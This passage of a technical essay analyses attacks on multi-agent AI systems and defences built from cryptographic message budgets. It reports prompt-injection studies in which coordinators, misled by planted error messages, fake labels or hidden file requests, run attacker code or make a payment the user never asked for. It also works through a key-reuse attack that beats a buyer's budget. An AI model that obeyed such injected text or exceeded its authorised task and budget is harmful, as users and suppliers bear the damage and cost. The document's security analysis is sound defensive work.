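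Liu and colleagues compromised the coordinator by adding malicious instructions to its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. They wrote a version for each of four goals. The coordinator ignores the debaters and returns an answer fixed in advance to produce a wrong answer. It tells the debaters to open a file outside the task to cause an unauthorised read. It calls a forbidden tool itself while preparing the result to cause an unauthorised write. It gives the debaters irrelevant calculations to drive up costs.

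The table compares this attack with one in which three of the five debaters collude on the same wrong answer. Each row covers 100 question-answering tasks.

| Attack | Model for all agents | Correct results turned wrong | Runs with an unauthorised read or write | Text processed, as a share of the normal amount (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised coordinator | GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 181% |
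| Three colluding debaters | GPT-4o | 28.30% | 49% | 73% |
| Three colluding debaters | GPT-5 | 6.90% | 12% | 62% |
| Three colluding debaters | GPT-6 Astra | 3.28% | 7% | 51% |

The share of results turned wrong is calculated only from tasks that the system gets right without an attack. GPT-4o's 28.30% works out to 15 of 53 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra's 3.28% to 2 of 61. The improvement over GPT-4o is large, but the gap between the two newer models is based on very few tasks.

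The 100% is unsurprising, as Liu and colleagues say. They intended the attack partly as a baseline for direct control. GPT-4o followed instructions to return a particular wrong answer, so the test mostly measures whether it obeys its system prompt. They report results for the newer models only on collusion, and GPT-6 Astra might well refuse some of these instructions. Refusal would not help against full corruption, because the adversary could replace the model with a few lines of code that print the wrong answer.

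Better debaters would not help either. Liu and colleagues write the result as

y = Agg(q, ρ₁, …, ρ₅),

where q is the task, ρ₁ to ρ₅ are the debaters' final answers, and Agg is whatever the coordinator does with them. An adversary who controls three debaters chooses three of the inputs and still has to get them past an honest Agg. An adversary who controls the coordinator chooses Agg itself, and can make it a constant that returns the wrong answer for every input. Say the debaters are independent and each is right 90% of the time. An honest coordinator that follows the majority is then right about 99% of the time. With the constant, the system is always wrong, and it stays wrong if the debaters become perfect.

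An honest coordinator can correct a wrong majority. In one run, three of five debaters had search results containing fabricated documents in which John Clarke had won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics. The other two had clean documents and correctly answered John Clauser. No debater changed its answer during the debate. The coordinator compared the sources behind the three reports for Clarke and the two for Clauser, and answered Clauser. A single agent with the fabricated documents answered Clarke.

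At most 3.26% of the honest debaters who started with the right answer switched to a wrong one under any of the attacks by malicious debaters. Collusion changed results mainly through the coordinator's final judgment. It was also much more effective than having each attacker push a different wrong answer, which turned only 11.32% of correct results wrong with three malicious debaters.

### How an honest coordinator gets hijacked

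An adversary can get many of the same results without the coordinator's keys or access to its system prompt. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) gave an early demonstration in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. They had three multi-agent frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, open files and web pages containing hostile content that imitated an error message. The agent that opened the content passed the message on as a report of what had happened, and the coordinator, which uses such reports to choose its next step, had the attacker's code run.

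Security researchers have long called this the confused deputy problem. Someone without the authority to do something tricks a program that has it, the deputy, into doing it for them. Here the deputy is the coordinator. It might distrust a request on a stranger's web page, but the stranger's request reaches it as a status report from one of its own agents.

With GPT-4o, the main web attack led to malicious code being run in 58% to 90% of runs, depending on the framework and the type of coordinator. When users asked for such code directly, GPT-4o never ran it and refused outright in 72% of cases. Older prompt-injection texts worked in at most 1% of runs. Caution by individual agents did not always stop the attack. In one run, an agent refused to write the malicious code, but another wrote it with a comment warning against running it, and a third ran it.

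These rates are now mainly of historical interest, because Triedman and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Gemini 1.5 models. The rates also varied with how the attack was delivered. When a single web page contained both the false error message and the code, the attack worked in 27% to 37% of runs with GPT-4o. The attack doesn't depend on a central coordinator either. In one AutoGen configuration, the agents took turns instead, and the main web attack still worked in 73% of runs with GPT-4o.

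*PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) later tested attacks on the plan by disguising hostile instructions as tool outputs and feeding them to the agent that divides up the task. The experiments covered nine models in 3,479 runs. GPT-5 was the most vulnerable, and attacks on it succeeded 68% of the time. Attacks on GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B almost never succeeded outright, but they still rearranged the plans, and a reviewing agent running on the same model reported no problems. DeepSeek-R1's plans did not change under any attack.

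Wang concludes that more capable models are more vulnerable, but the evidence is weak. DeepSeek-R1 is also a capable model, and GPT-5 resisted colluding debaters much better than GPT-4o in Liu and colleagues' tests. Wang's advice to use different models for the planner and the reviewer has better support. It would help a buyer against a hijacked planner, but not against an adversary who controls the coordinator and can leave the reviewer out.

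*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that, in a test on a six-agent system, hostile messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time and attacks that spread through the coordinator succeeded 28% of the time. Although they succeeded less often, the attacks through the coordinator did the most damage per success because they turned the compromise of one agent into a failure of the whole system.

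Sometimes a coordinator changes the task by treating an attacker's request as part of it. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs, the user asked the system to read a file and update an address. The attacker had inserted a request in the file for the agents to read an old bill as well, and the bill contained ordinary payment details. Two of the five debaters recommended paying the bill at first, and all five did after the debate. The coordinator updated the address, paid the 98.70 and described the payment as part of what the user had asked for. A single agent that read the same two files only updated the address.

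### Labels that decide whom the coordinator believes

A responder can also gain influence by how it presents itself. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* measures this on 1,890 tasks with 16 systems, built from eight models and three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools and subagents). The models include GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3. In each task, the coordinator has four subagents, one of which has a risky goal, such as following an instruction hidden in a web page. The coordinator sees labels that may state each subagent's model, its price tier or whether it comes from the coordinator's model family, and these labels can be false.

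The coordinator obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true and in 74.6% when they were reversed. The reversal may not explain the whole increase, because in the examples the paper prints, the set of models behind the labels also changed.

Even when another subagent contradicted the risky response, the coordinator adopted that response or let the risky subagent act in 72.0% of cases on average, and in 48.6% with GPT-5.6-Sol under the OpenCode harness. When coordinators were free to decide how many subagents to ask, 73.2% of tasks produced no contradicting evidence. When coordinators consulted all four subagents, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the correction came before the first action, and in 56.5% if it came afterwards.

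The benchmark also compares three defences, using Minimax-M3 as the coordinator. Hiding the labels worked most consistently, improving 20 of 24 measurements. Forcing a check before any action helped under two harnesses but mostly made results worse under the third, where few of the subagents' responses reached the coordinator. Proving that the labels were genuine raised the harm score under all three harnesses, though under one only from 16.7 to 16.9. The paper attributes this to proof making a label more persuasive. In the buyer's case, MAGIQ's signatures can establish that D's agent belongs to D, but a coordinator that takes this as a reason to believe D's claims is easier to mislead than one with no information about D.

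## How can responding agents enforce their own budgets?

A responding agent, B, cannot tell whether a request serves the buyer's task, but it can count requests and track time. Suppose B's owner allows each coordinator six messages and five minutes. B can enforce these limits on a corrupted coordinator by not answering once either is reached. A limit still holds when the coordinator is corrupted if the agent it protects does the counting and can refuse to continue.

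B's counter has to be in ordinary code, outside its language model. If B's prompt tells it to answer at most six questions, the model weighs that instruction against the rest of its input, some of which the coordinator writes. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, argue from experience with their own automated security testing platform that a limit given only in a prompt fails when the agent's input contains arguments against it. In their design, a deterministic program between the models and the tools decides whether each proposed call runs and sets a per-call and a per-session limit for every tool.

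### What B checks at each request

In MAGIQ, B sets two counters and a deadline during the handshake. One counter starts at B's message budget, the most messages B's owner lets it send in the session. The other starts at the message budget the buyer gave the coordinator. The deadline is the current time plus B's own time budget.

When a request arrives, B does the following.

1. If B's own counter has reached zero, B replies that the quota is exhausted and closes the connection.
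2. If the deadline has passed, B replies that the session has expired and closes the connection.
3. B checks the request's MAC, and checks that the request repeats the last token B sent. An old request would repeat an older token, so the coordinator cannot replay it.
4. B checks the coordinator's new token against the previous one.
5. B runs its model on the request, sends the answer with a token of its own, and reduces both counters by one.

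Avizheh and colleagues leave the fourth step out of their main description of the protocol but include it in their appendix on budgets. Only the fifth step uses the model, so refusing a request takes B almost no computation.

An implementation should probably change two details. B reduces its counters after sending the answer, so two requests that arrive together might both pass the first step when B has only one message left. Reducing the counters before starting the model would be safer. B also checks the clock only when a request arrives. If a request arrives one second before the deadline and the model takes 30 seconds, B sends the answer 29 seconds late. To stop exactly on time, B needs a timer that can interrupt the model.

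### Hash-chain tokens

B could enforce its own limit with only the counter and clock. The coordinator's tokens let B enforce the buyer's limit too. Without them, a corrupted coordinator could tell B that the buyer allows it a thousand messages, and B couldn't check.

Suppose the buyer allows ten. The coordinator starts from a value s₀ and computes

s_j = H(s_(j−1), j, session, peer), for j = 1, …, 10,

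where H is the hash function, "session" is the session's identifier and "peer" is B's name. The coordinator sends the last value, s₁₀, to the buyer's software, which signs it together with the number 10. The tokens then work as follows.

1. With its first message, the coordinator sends B the signature, s₁₀ and s₉. B verifies the signature and computes H(s₉, 10, session, B). If the result is s₁₀, B accepts the message.
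2. The second message reveals s₈, and B checks that H(s₈, 9, session, B) gives s₉.
3. The exchange continues like this until the tenth message reveals s₀ and uses up the chain.

B only has to remember the latest value and the count. B also builds a chain for its own answers, b₀ to b₆, and its owner signs the last value. An honest coordinator can use that chain to detect when a corrupted B exceeds its owner's limit.

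Each extra input to the hash prevents a particular kind of cheating. If the chain did not contain B's name, the coordinator could spend ten tokens with B and the same ten with C, and neither supplier would notice. With the name included, C computes H(s₉, 10, session, C), gets a value other than s₁₀, and refuses. The session identifier prevents the coordinator from reusing Monday's chain in Tuesday's session. The index j ties each value to one place in the chain, so the other side can track which token comes next and see where any cheating began. The index is probably the least important of the three, because the counter and the one-way hash already force the tokens into order.

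These inputs stop the coordinator from spending one chain twice, but it can still request a second chain. The buyer's software therefore has to limit how many chains it signs, which is harder when the budget covers several responders.

The technique comes from PayWord, a scheme for buying web pages at a cent each that Rivest and Shamir described in *PayWord and MicroMint* (1996). The customer signs the end of a hash chain once for each vendor, then reveals one value from the chain per cent spent. This avoids signing every payment, which was slow because a typical workstation of the time could produce two signatures a second but compute 20,000 hashes. Rivest and Shamir credit Lamport, Haller and Winternitz with earlier uses of such chains, for access control and one-time signatures. PayWord's tokens are specific to one vendor, and the vendor has to remember which chains it has already redeemed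 or a customer can spend them again.

### If the other side can compute the seed

Rivest and Shamir start each chain from a random value. Avizheh and colleagues also call their seed random, but they print it as

s₀ = PRF(session, coordinator, B, chain number).

The outputs of a pseudorandom function (PRF) look random to anyone who lacks its secret key, but this formula has no key. The omission may be more than a notation error, because B is supposed to recompute s₀ from the formula as a final check after the last token, and the simulator in the proof computes seeds with the public hash function.

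B knows the session identifier and both names. If the seed really has no secret key, B can compute s₀, and from it all ten of the coordinator's tokens, before the coordinator has sent any. The coordinator can do the same with B's tokens.

B's limits would still hold, because they depend on B's counter and clock. The buyer's limit of ten would also hold as long as B is honest and keeps count. An outsider who guessed the inputs could not insert messages, because each message also needs a MAC under the session key. But the tokens would no longer be evidence of how many messages the coordinator sent, because a dishonest B could receive two messages, present all ten tokens, and claim that the coordinator had sent ten. The chain would then do no more than a note signed by the buyer that permits ten messages to B in this session, with B keeping count.

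This looks easy to repair. The coordinator can pick the seed at random, as in PayWord, and the protocol can drop the final check, since both sides already know from their counters that the chain has run out. If the check serves some other purpose, the coordinator could use a secret key and reveal it with the last token.

### Six messages and five minutes

Suppose the buyer authorises the coordinator for 10 messages and 60 minutes, and B allows 6 messages and 5 minutes. A corrupted coordinator sends requests as fast as B answers them.

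| Message from the coordinator | Its token | B's token in reply | Messages B has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s₉ | b₅ | 5 |
| 2 | s₈ | b₄ | 4 |
| 3 to 5 | s₇ to s₅ | b₃ to b₁ | 3 to 1 |
| 6 | s₄ | b₀ | 0 |
| 7 | s₃ | None, because B refuses | 0 |

B refuses the seventh request because its own counter is at zero. The request is otherwise valid, with a correct MAC and a genuine token, and the buyer has authorised three more after it. The session limit is therefore min(10, 6) = 6.

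If the coordinator works slowly, the session reaches its time limit before its message limit. Suppose the coordinator has sent four messages when the five minutes run out, and sends a fifth twenty seconds later. B refuses it, although B's message limit would allow two more and the coordinator still has almost 55 minutes under the buyer's limit.

Now suppose the buyer is stricter, allowing 4 messages and 3 minutes, while B still allows 6 messages and 5 minutes. The message limit becomes min(4, 6) = 4 even if the coordinator is corrupted, because the buyer signed a chain with only 4 tokens and B rejects a fifth message. The time limit stays at 5 minutes because the buyer's signature covers the end of the chain and its length, but not the time budget. The coordinator states that budget in the opening message, which it signs with its own key, so an adversary can write any number there. B ignores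 the number and calculates the deadline from its own policy. If both agents are honest, the 3-minute limit applies because the coordinator stops then. If only one is honest, only that agent's own time limit is enforced.

B also sees every message it has to count, but it can't see how long the coordinator has been working on the task. The buyer could solve this by signing a deadline, such as three o'clock, which B could compare with its own clock. MAGIQ doesn't include a signed deadline.

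The limit of four depends only on B's check of the buyer's signature, since the theorem does not cover limits that the buyer sets for a corrupted coordinator. The formal definitions also seem to count differently from the protocol. In the definition of a two-agent session, a single counter counts both requests and answers, and the session ends when it passes the lower budget. With a budget of six, B could give only three answers, whereas the protocol allows six. The environment could tell the two worlds apart by asking a fourth question. Presumably the definition should have a separate counter for each direction.

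A smaller ambiguity is whether B's first reply in the handshake includes an answer. Avizheh and colleagues include it in one description but omit it in another. The handshake uses up a token on each side, so if that reply contains no answer, a budget of six gets the coordinator five answers.

### SAGA's access tokens

*SAGA* protects the responder with a simpler mechanism. B's owner makes a batch of one-time keys in advance, signs the public halves and leaves them with the Provider. A coordinator contacting B gets one of these keys. B and the coordinator combine it with the coordinator's long-term key to derive a shared secret. B then creates an access token containing a random number, its issue and expiry times, a request limit and the coordinator's public key, and encrypts it under the shared secret. The coordinator attaches the token to every request, and B checks that the token belongs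 to this coordinator, has not expired and has not reached its request limit.

This enforces B's own limits about as well as MAGIQ does, because B sets them and keeps the count. One of the eight attackers in SAGA's tests contacted its victim with a valid token. SAGA let it in, but the abuse could last only until the token expired or reached its quota. MAGIQ's chains add a limit that the buyer sets for the coordinator and a way for an honest coordinator to check B's count, but neither does much for a supplier that cares only about its own bill.

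A budget written into a token limits spending only if someone keeps a running total. In *AIP* (2026), a protocol for passing authority from one agent to another, a token can state a budget of 50 cents. The party that checks the token confirms that the stated budget is not negative, but it does not add up what the agent has spent. AIP leaves that to the software that runs the agents. If that software does not keep a total, an agent could presumably spend 50 cents ten times under the same token.

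In both SAGA and MAGIQ, the Provider limits how often a coordinator can come back. If both owners allow ten sessions, a limit of six messages per session allows 60 messages in total. The limit on sessions fails if the Provider is corrupted. According to Laws and colleagues, a malicious Provider in SAGA could hand out extra one-time keys or tamper with the contact counters. The batch of keys still sets an upper limit in SAGA, provided that B discards each key after use, because the Provider can't sign new keys in the owner's name. MAGIQ has no such batch, so a dishonest Provider could admit the same coordinator as often as it liked. B would then need to count sessions as well as messages.

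### What the checks cost

Avizheh and colleagues measured MAGIQ on a 16-core workstation, averaging over 100 runs, and compared it with SAGA.

| Step | MAGIQ | SAGA |
|---|---|---|
| Registering a user, once (user's side) | 36.2 s | 2.3 ms |
| Registering an agent, once (user's side) | 36.0 s | 15.1 ms |
| Handshake, coordinator | 4.01 ms | 3.17 ms |
| Handshake, responder | 4.71 ms | 1.83 ms |
| Handshake, signature by the user's software | 1.55 ms | Not needed |
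| Each message, agent that opened the session | 0.03 ms | 1.44 ms |
| Each message, responder | 0.03 ms | 0.26 ms |
| Data for setting up a session | 88.65 KB | 2.12 KB |
| Data for each request | 0.56 KB | 0.59 KB |
| Total delay for a two-agent task | 0.176 s | 0.165 s |

Registration takes so long because MAGIQ's signature scheme has to compute a large tree of one-time signing keys in advance. After that, nearly all the computation goes into setting up a session. Each further message needs only a few hashes, which is less computation than a message needs in SAGA.

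The 0.176-second figure is for a coordinator in Europe, a responder in Asia and a Provider on the US west coast, with up to ten requests per session. Cryptography takes about 20 milliseconds of that, and the rest is one round trip to the Provider, which SAGA also needs. The language models took 7 to 36 seconds in these two-agent tasks.

Tight limits are therefore practical. A coordinator with 100 requests for B needs 10 sessions if B allows ten messages in each, and 17 if B allows six. At 0.176 seconds per session, the total delay rises from about 1.8 to 3 seconds. The 17 sessions also need about 1.5 megabytes of setup data, compared with 36 kilobytes in SAGA, which could matter on a slow connection. Even if 100 agents each opened a new session every minute, all day, the Provider would need only about seven minutes of computing time per day to check the contact rules.

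B's owner has to sign the end of a new chain for every session, so the owner's signing software must be available whenever a coordinator calls. The timings don't reflect this requirement, which was easy to meet in Avizheh and colleagues' tests because users and agents shared a machine. For a supplier that keeps its signing key elsewhere for safety, each session would also include the time needed to reach the key. SAGA avoids signing for every session by having the owner sign a batch of keys in advance.

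### What a message count leaves open

If one adversary controls both the coordinator and D, no budget limits their exchanges, because neither will refuse the other's requests. B and C still enforce their own limits, but D's owner may get a large bill from its model provider.

Even with an honest responder, a limit of six messages does little to limit computation, because the text of a single request can make a model do far more work than usual. *Clawdrain* (2026) describes several ways to do this, including prompts that keep a model from ending its answer and decoy problems, hidden in retrieved material, that make it reason at length. A corrupted coordinator could put a decoy problem into each of its six requests, and B's counter would still go down by one each time.

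Message budgets work better against attacks that consume resources over many exchanges. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes a malicious tool that draws the agent calling it into a long series of further calls, while the agent still completes its task correctly. D could try this on an honest coordinator by answering each question with a reason to ask another. A budget of ten messages would stop the coordinator after the tenth.

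Limiting cost directly requires measuring it. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) treats excess consumption as harmful even when the agent completes its task, and has the host track resource use in a ledger that the attacker cannot modify. The attacker in that paper controls only what the agent reads, so the ledger would not protect anyone if it were kept on a corrupted coordinator's own host. It would be useful on B's host, because B's owner controls that host and pays for the model.

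In PayWord, a customer who has just revealed the second value can pay five cents at once by revealing the seventh next. B could likewise require one token for a simple price quote and five for a request that needs long calculations, whereas MAGIQ always requires one. B would still have to estimate the work before doing it, which is difficult with a language model, or cut the model off when the tokens for that request ran out.

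Some harm has little to do with cost. One short answer can reveal B's whole price list, and one short request can order 10,000 parts. Muruaga therefore sets six ceilings on an agent's authority: compute cost, irreversible effects, total possible damage, the sensitivity of data, the combining of data or actions across domains, and the number of times agents can pass a task on. The surrounding infrastructure tracks these ceilings, and each can only go down as one agent delegates to the next. Limiting what B reveals requires measuring information, which a message count does not do.

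An adversary can also try to get around a budget by using more agents. Copies of a corrupted coordinator that use the same keys share its name, so they gain nothing as long as B and the Provider count by name. *SAGA* relies on this, treating a copied agent as its parent, with the parent's permissions and tokens. Agents with new names are more dangerous, because in both systems a contact rule can cover every agent of a certain kind at a company, and the Provider counts each matching agent separately. If the rule allows each agent ten sessions of six messages and the company registers 50 matching agents, B may have to answer 3,000 messages. B could prevent this by counting per owner, since each agent's name contains its owner's identifier. An adversary with many false owners could get around this too, so B also depends on the Provider to check that every user is a real person.

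A corrupted coordinator can also use the budget to harm its own user, the buyer. If it uses up B's budget on six pointless questions, B correctly refuses the buyer's real question, and the buyer learns only that B is not answering. No budget size prevents this waste, because B cannot tell a pointless question from a useful one, and a larger budget would leave B more exposed.

In SAGA, this kind of waste can affect other customers. B's one-time keys come from a single pool, which held 100 keys in Avizheh and colleagues' comparison. If B's rules allow each agent 25 keys, four corrupted coordinators can use up the pool without breaking any rule. The Provider then has to turn away every coordinator that needs a new key, honest or not, until B's owner uploads more.

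## Can the user's total budget hold across many responders?

Suppose the buyer allows the coordinator 40 messages in total, however many suppliers it contacts. B can still count the messages in its own session and refuse any beyond that session's limit. But B doesn't know how many messages C and D have answered, so it can't tell whether a message is the coordinator's tenth or fiftieth. Only the coordinator sees every session, and it is the agent the buyer wants to restrain.

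Honest agents have the same difficulty. Heng (2026) proves in *Global Coherence* that agents cannot protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. With a budget of 10, two agents can each see that nothing has been spent and then each spend 6, for a total of 12. Heng also ran teams of three agents on a task with a limit of 20 commands per team. Ordinary teams issued 57 to 72. Showing the agents a running count cut the median from 70 to 29, but four of five teams still exceeded the limit. No team exceeded it when the software around the agents refused the 21st command, or when it gave one agent a fixed quota of 14 and another a quota of 6.

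So to enforce a shared limit, either someone must track the total and be able to refuse requests, or the total must be divided into parts that different parties can check separately, as in MAGIQ.

### Dividing 40 messages in advance

A single chain of 40 tokens would not work. Suppose B has received the first ten tokens, and the coordinator opens a session with C by revealing the eleventh. C can hash forward to the signed end value and confirm that the token is genuine, but it can't tell whether D has already received the same token. Avizheh and colleagues reject this design because every responder would need to know which tokens had been spent elsewhere.

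Their scheme for a fixed plan uses m separate chains of n tokens each, where m × n is the total budget. For 40 messages, the buyer might choose 4 chains of 10 tokens each.

1. The coordinator decides whom to contact and makes four chains, with at least one for each responder. With three suppliers, it could make two chains for B and one each for C and D. The responder's name goes into every step of its chain.
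2. The coordinator sends the four end values to the buyer's software.
3. The software builds a Merkle tree over them, signs the root together with the number 10, and returns the tree and the signature.
4. When the coordinator opens its session with B, it sends the signed root, the end value of B's chain, the first token, and the two neighbouring hashes that connect the end value to the root.
5. B verifies the signature, recomputes the root, and checks that the token leads to the end value when hashed with B's own name. It then counts down from 10.

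The tree has four leaves, and each allows one responder to accept up to ten messages. Honest responders therefore accept at most 4 × 10 = 40 messages in total, even if none of them knows that the others exist.

This would fail if the coordinator could use one leaf at two responders. A chain made for B does not verify at C, because C hashes with its own name. A corrupted coordinator could instead try to build one chain for B and another for C that end in the same value e. It would need values x and y such that

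H(x, 10, session 1, B) = e = H(y, 10, session 2, C).

These are two different inputs with the same hash, which nobody can feasibly find. B also has to remember the chains it has accepted, as PayWord's vendors do.

This scheme wastes tokens. If D gives its final answer after three messages, the other seven tokens in its chain can't be used elsewhere. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe this as the usual drawback of fixed splitting, which is safe but leaves the shares of idle branches unused. Their own protocol lets branches pass on unused shares, but it relies on the software that stores the balances, so it would not help if that software ran on a corrupted coordinator's machine. Shorter chains waste less. With eight chains of five tokens, D would leave only two unused, but each Merkle proof would grow from two hashes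 to three.

### What the buyer signs

The buyer's software can't tell from the end values whether the coordinator made the chains for B, C and D or for agents that the adversary controls. The signature therefore limits how many messages can be sent, but not who receives them. The Provider's contact rules narrow the choice of recipients, but a rule that allows every parts supplier also allows any that the adversary controls.

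The buyer could close this gap with little computation. If the coordinator also sent the seed, name and session identifier for each chain, the buyer's software could recompute all four chains with 40 hashes and compare the names with a list of approved suppliers.

Signing unexamined values may also let a corrupted coordinator enlarge the tree. The buyer's software hashes each end value before combining the hashes in pairs. The coordinator could build two chains, hash their end values, join the two hashes and submit the result as a single end value. When the buyer's software hashes that result, it gets the same node that a tree with one more level would contain. The coordinator can then prove that two chains belong to the tree where the buyer counted one, and it can repeat this for as many chains as it likes.

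B would receive three neighbouring hashes instead of two but doesn't know how many to expect, because the buyer signs the root and the chain length but not the number of chains. The buyer's software can prevent this by rejecting any value longer than one hash. Avizheh and colleagues don't mention this check, though a careful programmer would probably include it. The software must also refuse to sign a second tree for the same task.

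### When the plan can change

If the coordinator turns to a fourth supplier, E, during the task, it has no chain with E's name. It could build one and ask the buyer's software to sign a new tree, but Avizheh and colleagues think this takes too many interactions. In their alternative, the buyer hands over one-time signing keys at the start.

A one-time key can safely sign only one message. In Lamport's version, the private key contains two secret numbers for each bit of the message, and the signature reveals one number from each pair, depending on whether the bit is 0 or 1. A second signature reveals the other number in many pairs, and a stranger can then combine the revealed numbers to sign messages the owner never saw.

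To set a total of 40, the buyer makes four key pairs, builds a Merkle tree over the public keys, and signs the root together with the number 10. The coordinator gets the tree and all four private keys. When it chooses E, it builds a chain of ten tokens with E's name and signs the end value with an unused key. E checks this signature, the proof that the key belongs to the tree, and the buyer's signature on the root. The total is again 4 × 10 = 40, provided the coordinator uses each key only once.

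Avizheh and colleagues assume that "secure state management" prevents the reuse of one-time signing keys. An honest coordinator can keep a record of the keys it has used. But a corrupted coordinator has the private keys, and nothing in the mathematics stops it from signing twice with the same one. Signers are meant to use each key only once because reuse exposes them to forgery. That risk doesn't deter a coordinator that wants to overspend the buyer's budget.

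Suppose 12 suppliers would each accept 10 messages. The corrupted coordinator builds 12 chains, each with the right supplier's name, and uses each key to sign three of them. All the suppliers' checks succeed. The fifth supplier, whose chain has the same key as the first supplier's, receives exactly what it would receive if the key were new, so no rule could make it accept the honest request and refuse the dishonest one. Together the suppliers answer 120 messages, though the limit is 40.

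The coordinator could do this even with a single key. If every supplier remembers the keys it has seen, each will accept at most four chains from this tree. The buyer's total limit of 40 then becomes a limit of 40 per supplier. The suppliers' own limits and the Provider's contact rules still apply.

This attack follows from the published description of the protocol, and the full version of the paper, with the deferred proof, may add a safeguard. But Avizheh and colleagues also want responders to notice overspending "just using their local views", which looks unattainable here. Zhu and Wang prove that branches cut off from each other can spend safely only from shares that were exclusively theirs beforehand. A chain with B's name, under a root the buyer has signed, is such a share. With a signing key, the coordinator chooses the name later and can choose several, so no share belongs exclusively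 to one responder beforehand.

### The same problem in electronic cash

Chaum, Fiat and Naor (1990) ask in *Untraceable Electronic Cash* what prevents someone from copying an electronic coin and spending the copies at different shops. A shop out of contact with the bank is in the same position as the fifth supplier. Designers of electronic cash have found three remedies, and each could work for message budgets.

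One is an online check, in which the shop asks the bank about every coin before accepting it. Chaum and colleagues call this rather expensive, and *A Gentle Introduction to Blind signatures* (2025) notes that it requires every participant to be online. This matters less in MAGIQ, because the coordinator already contacts the Provider before each session. At present the Provider would authorise all 12 sessions, because it counts separately for each pair of agents and each session is the first for its pair. It could also keep a list of the one-time keys it has seen, refuse any repeats, and put the approved key into the entry token for that supplier. The Provider would then learn which sessions belong to the same task. Muruaga's infrastructure would likewise check every action an agent proposes against the budget.

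The buyer's own software could do this job by signing each new chain, an option Avizheh and colleagues reject. The prepaid version of PayWord makes the same tradeoff by requiring the broker to sign every chain. Rejecting this option seems hasty because the user's signature takes less than two milliseconds and Avizheh and colleagues assume that the user and the coordinator communicate locally.

Trusted hardware could also enforce single use. A chip would hold the four keys, sign once with each key, then erase that key. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2026), a survey of digital payment designs, reports that preventing double spending offline requires such hardware, and that a compromised device may allow unlimited double spending. *Offline Digital Euro* (2024) argues that relying on hardware is unrealistic because one break would invalidate the whole cash system. This objection is weaker for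 message budgets, since a broken chip exposes only one buyer's budget. MAGIQ already relies on trusted hardware to protect the buyer's signing software. But a malicious host would have physical access to the coordinator's chip and plenty of time to attack it.

The remaining remedy is to compare records afterwards. In Chaum and colleagues' scheme, each coin hides the customer's account number u in many pairs of numbers. Each pair is a random number a and a ⊕ u, where ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Either number alone looks random, but combining the two with ⊕ gives u. The shop chooses at random which number of each pair the customer must reveal. After one payment, the bank has one number from each pair and learns nothing about who paid. If the customer spends the coin again, the second shop almost certainly asks for the other number in at least one pair,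 and the bank can compute u. With 20 pairs, the chance that both shops make the same choices is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. *Automatic Teller Machines for Offline E-cash* (2026) proves for a newer scheme that a double spender can avoid identification only by breaking one of the underlying cryptographic tools.

The comparison is simpler here because the coordinator isn't anonymous. If the first and fifth suppliers compare their opening messages, they find two different end values signed with the same one-time key, which an honest coordinator never produces. The coordinator's own signature on each opening message also covers the end value, so the two messages show that its long-term key was also used.

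Bringing the messages together is harder. Shops deposit coins because they want to be paid, so every copy ends up at the bank. PayWord's vendors redeem their tokens daily, and the broker may refuse to pay if a customer's total spending across vendors exceeds a daily limit. But suppliers that answer price requests have nothing to redeem. The buyer could ask them for their opening messages, but doesn't know which suppliers the coordinator contacted. The Provider knows and could give the buyer a list. *AIP* records the actual cost of completed work for audit, but these records would also help only if someone collected them and added up the costs.

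By the time anyone compares, the suppliers have answered 120 messages. *Perspectives on Objectives and Design Principles in Offline Payments* (2025) describes the same delay with offline money, where double spending is usually discovered once everyone is online again. The risk of being caught may deter an operator with a reputation to lose, but it is unlikely to deter a thief with stolen keys. The online check looks best for MAGIQ because it stops the eleventh message on a reused key and needs no new party.

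### The total time limit

The buyer may also set a time limit for the whole task, say 60 minutes. In MAGIQ, the coordinator itself checks this limit before each new request, so a corrupted coordinator can skip the check. Each supplier enforces its own session deadline, but the coordinator can open sessions one after another, so twelve suppliers that allow ten minutes each give it two hours. It could probably save a chain for next week, because the buyer's signature on the root includes no date. PayWord's signed commitments include a date, and the broker stops honouring them a day after that date.

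A deadline signed by the buyer, the remedy for a single session, would also work here. Every supplier could enforce it without hearing from the others because, unlike the number of messages left for C, it does not depend on what the coordinator has done with B.

### The policy-change clause

In the ideal functionality for composite sessions, a single trusted party counts messages against the buyer's total and checks each session against the overall deadline. These two limits make up the coordinator's policy, which the adversary may replace by sending a ChangePolicy message. The adversary can therefore raise the limits from 40 messages and 60 minutes to 4,000 messages and a year, and the trusted party will enforce the new limits.

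In the proof, the clause lets the simulator copy the budgets that a corrupted coordinator states in its opening message into a ChangePolicy message, so that the trusted party works with the same numbers. This matches what the protocol allows for the time budget, but for the message budget it gives the adversary more freedom than the fixed-plan protocol does, which requires the buyer's signature. In the published proof for composite sessions with a corrupted coordinator, the simulator also handles each session separately, with no step that checks a Merkle proof or adds up the messages.

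A narrower clause could let the adversary replace the message budget only with a number the buyer has signed. The theorem for fixed plans would then cover the buyer's total, and it would probably still be true if the buyer's software checks the size of each value it signs. The theorem for changing plans would be false, because an environment could have a corrupted coordinator reuse a key to collect a 41st answer, which the trusted party would refuse to give. Under the present clause, the simulator can avoid this mismatch by first raising the limit to 120. A complete proof for changing plans could therefore be correct even though the buyer's total does not hold.

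The limits in the running example differ in who enforces them when the coordinator is corrupted and the responders are honest.

| Limit | Who enforces it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| B's own message and time limits | B | The theorem |
| Contact rules and sessions per pair of agents | The Provider | The theorem, which assumes an honest Provider |
| The buyer's limit of 10 messages per chain | The responder that receives the chain | The buyer's signature and the hash function, outside the theorem |
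| The buyer's total of 40, fixed plan | The buyer's software and all the responders | The buyer's signature on the root and the hash function, outside the theorem |
| The buyer's total of 40, changing plan | Nobody | The assumption that the coordinator does not reuse keys |
| The buyer's total of 60 minutes | Nobody | The coordinator's own check of the time |

A buyer who needs the total of 40 to hold should therefore fix the plan in advance, or have their own software sign each new chain.

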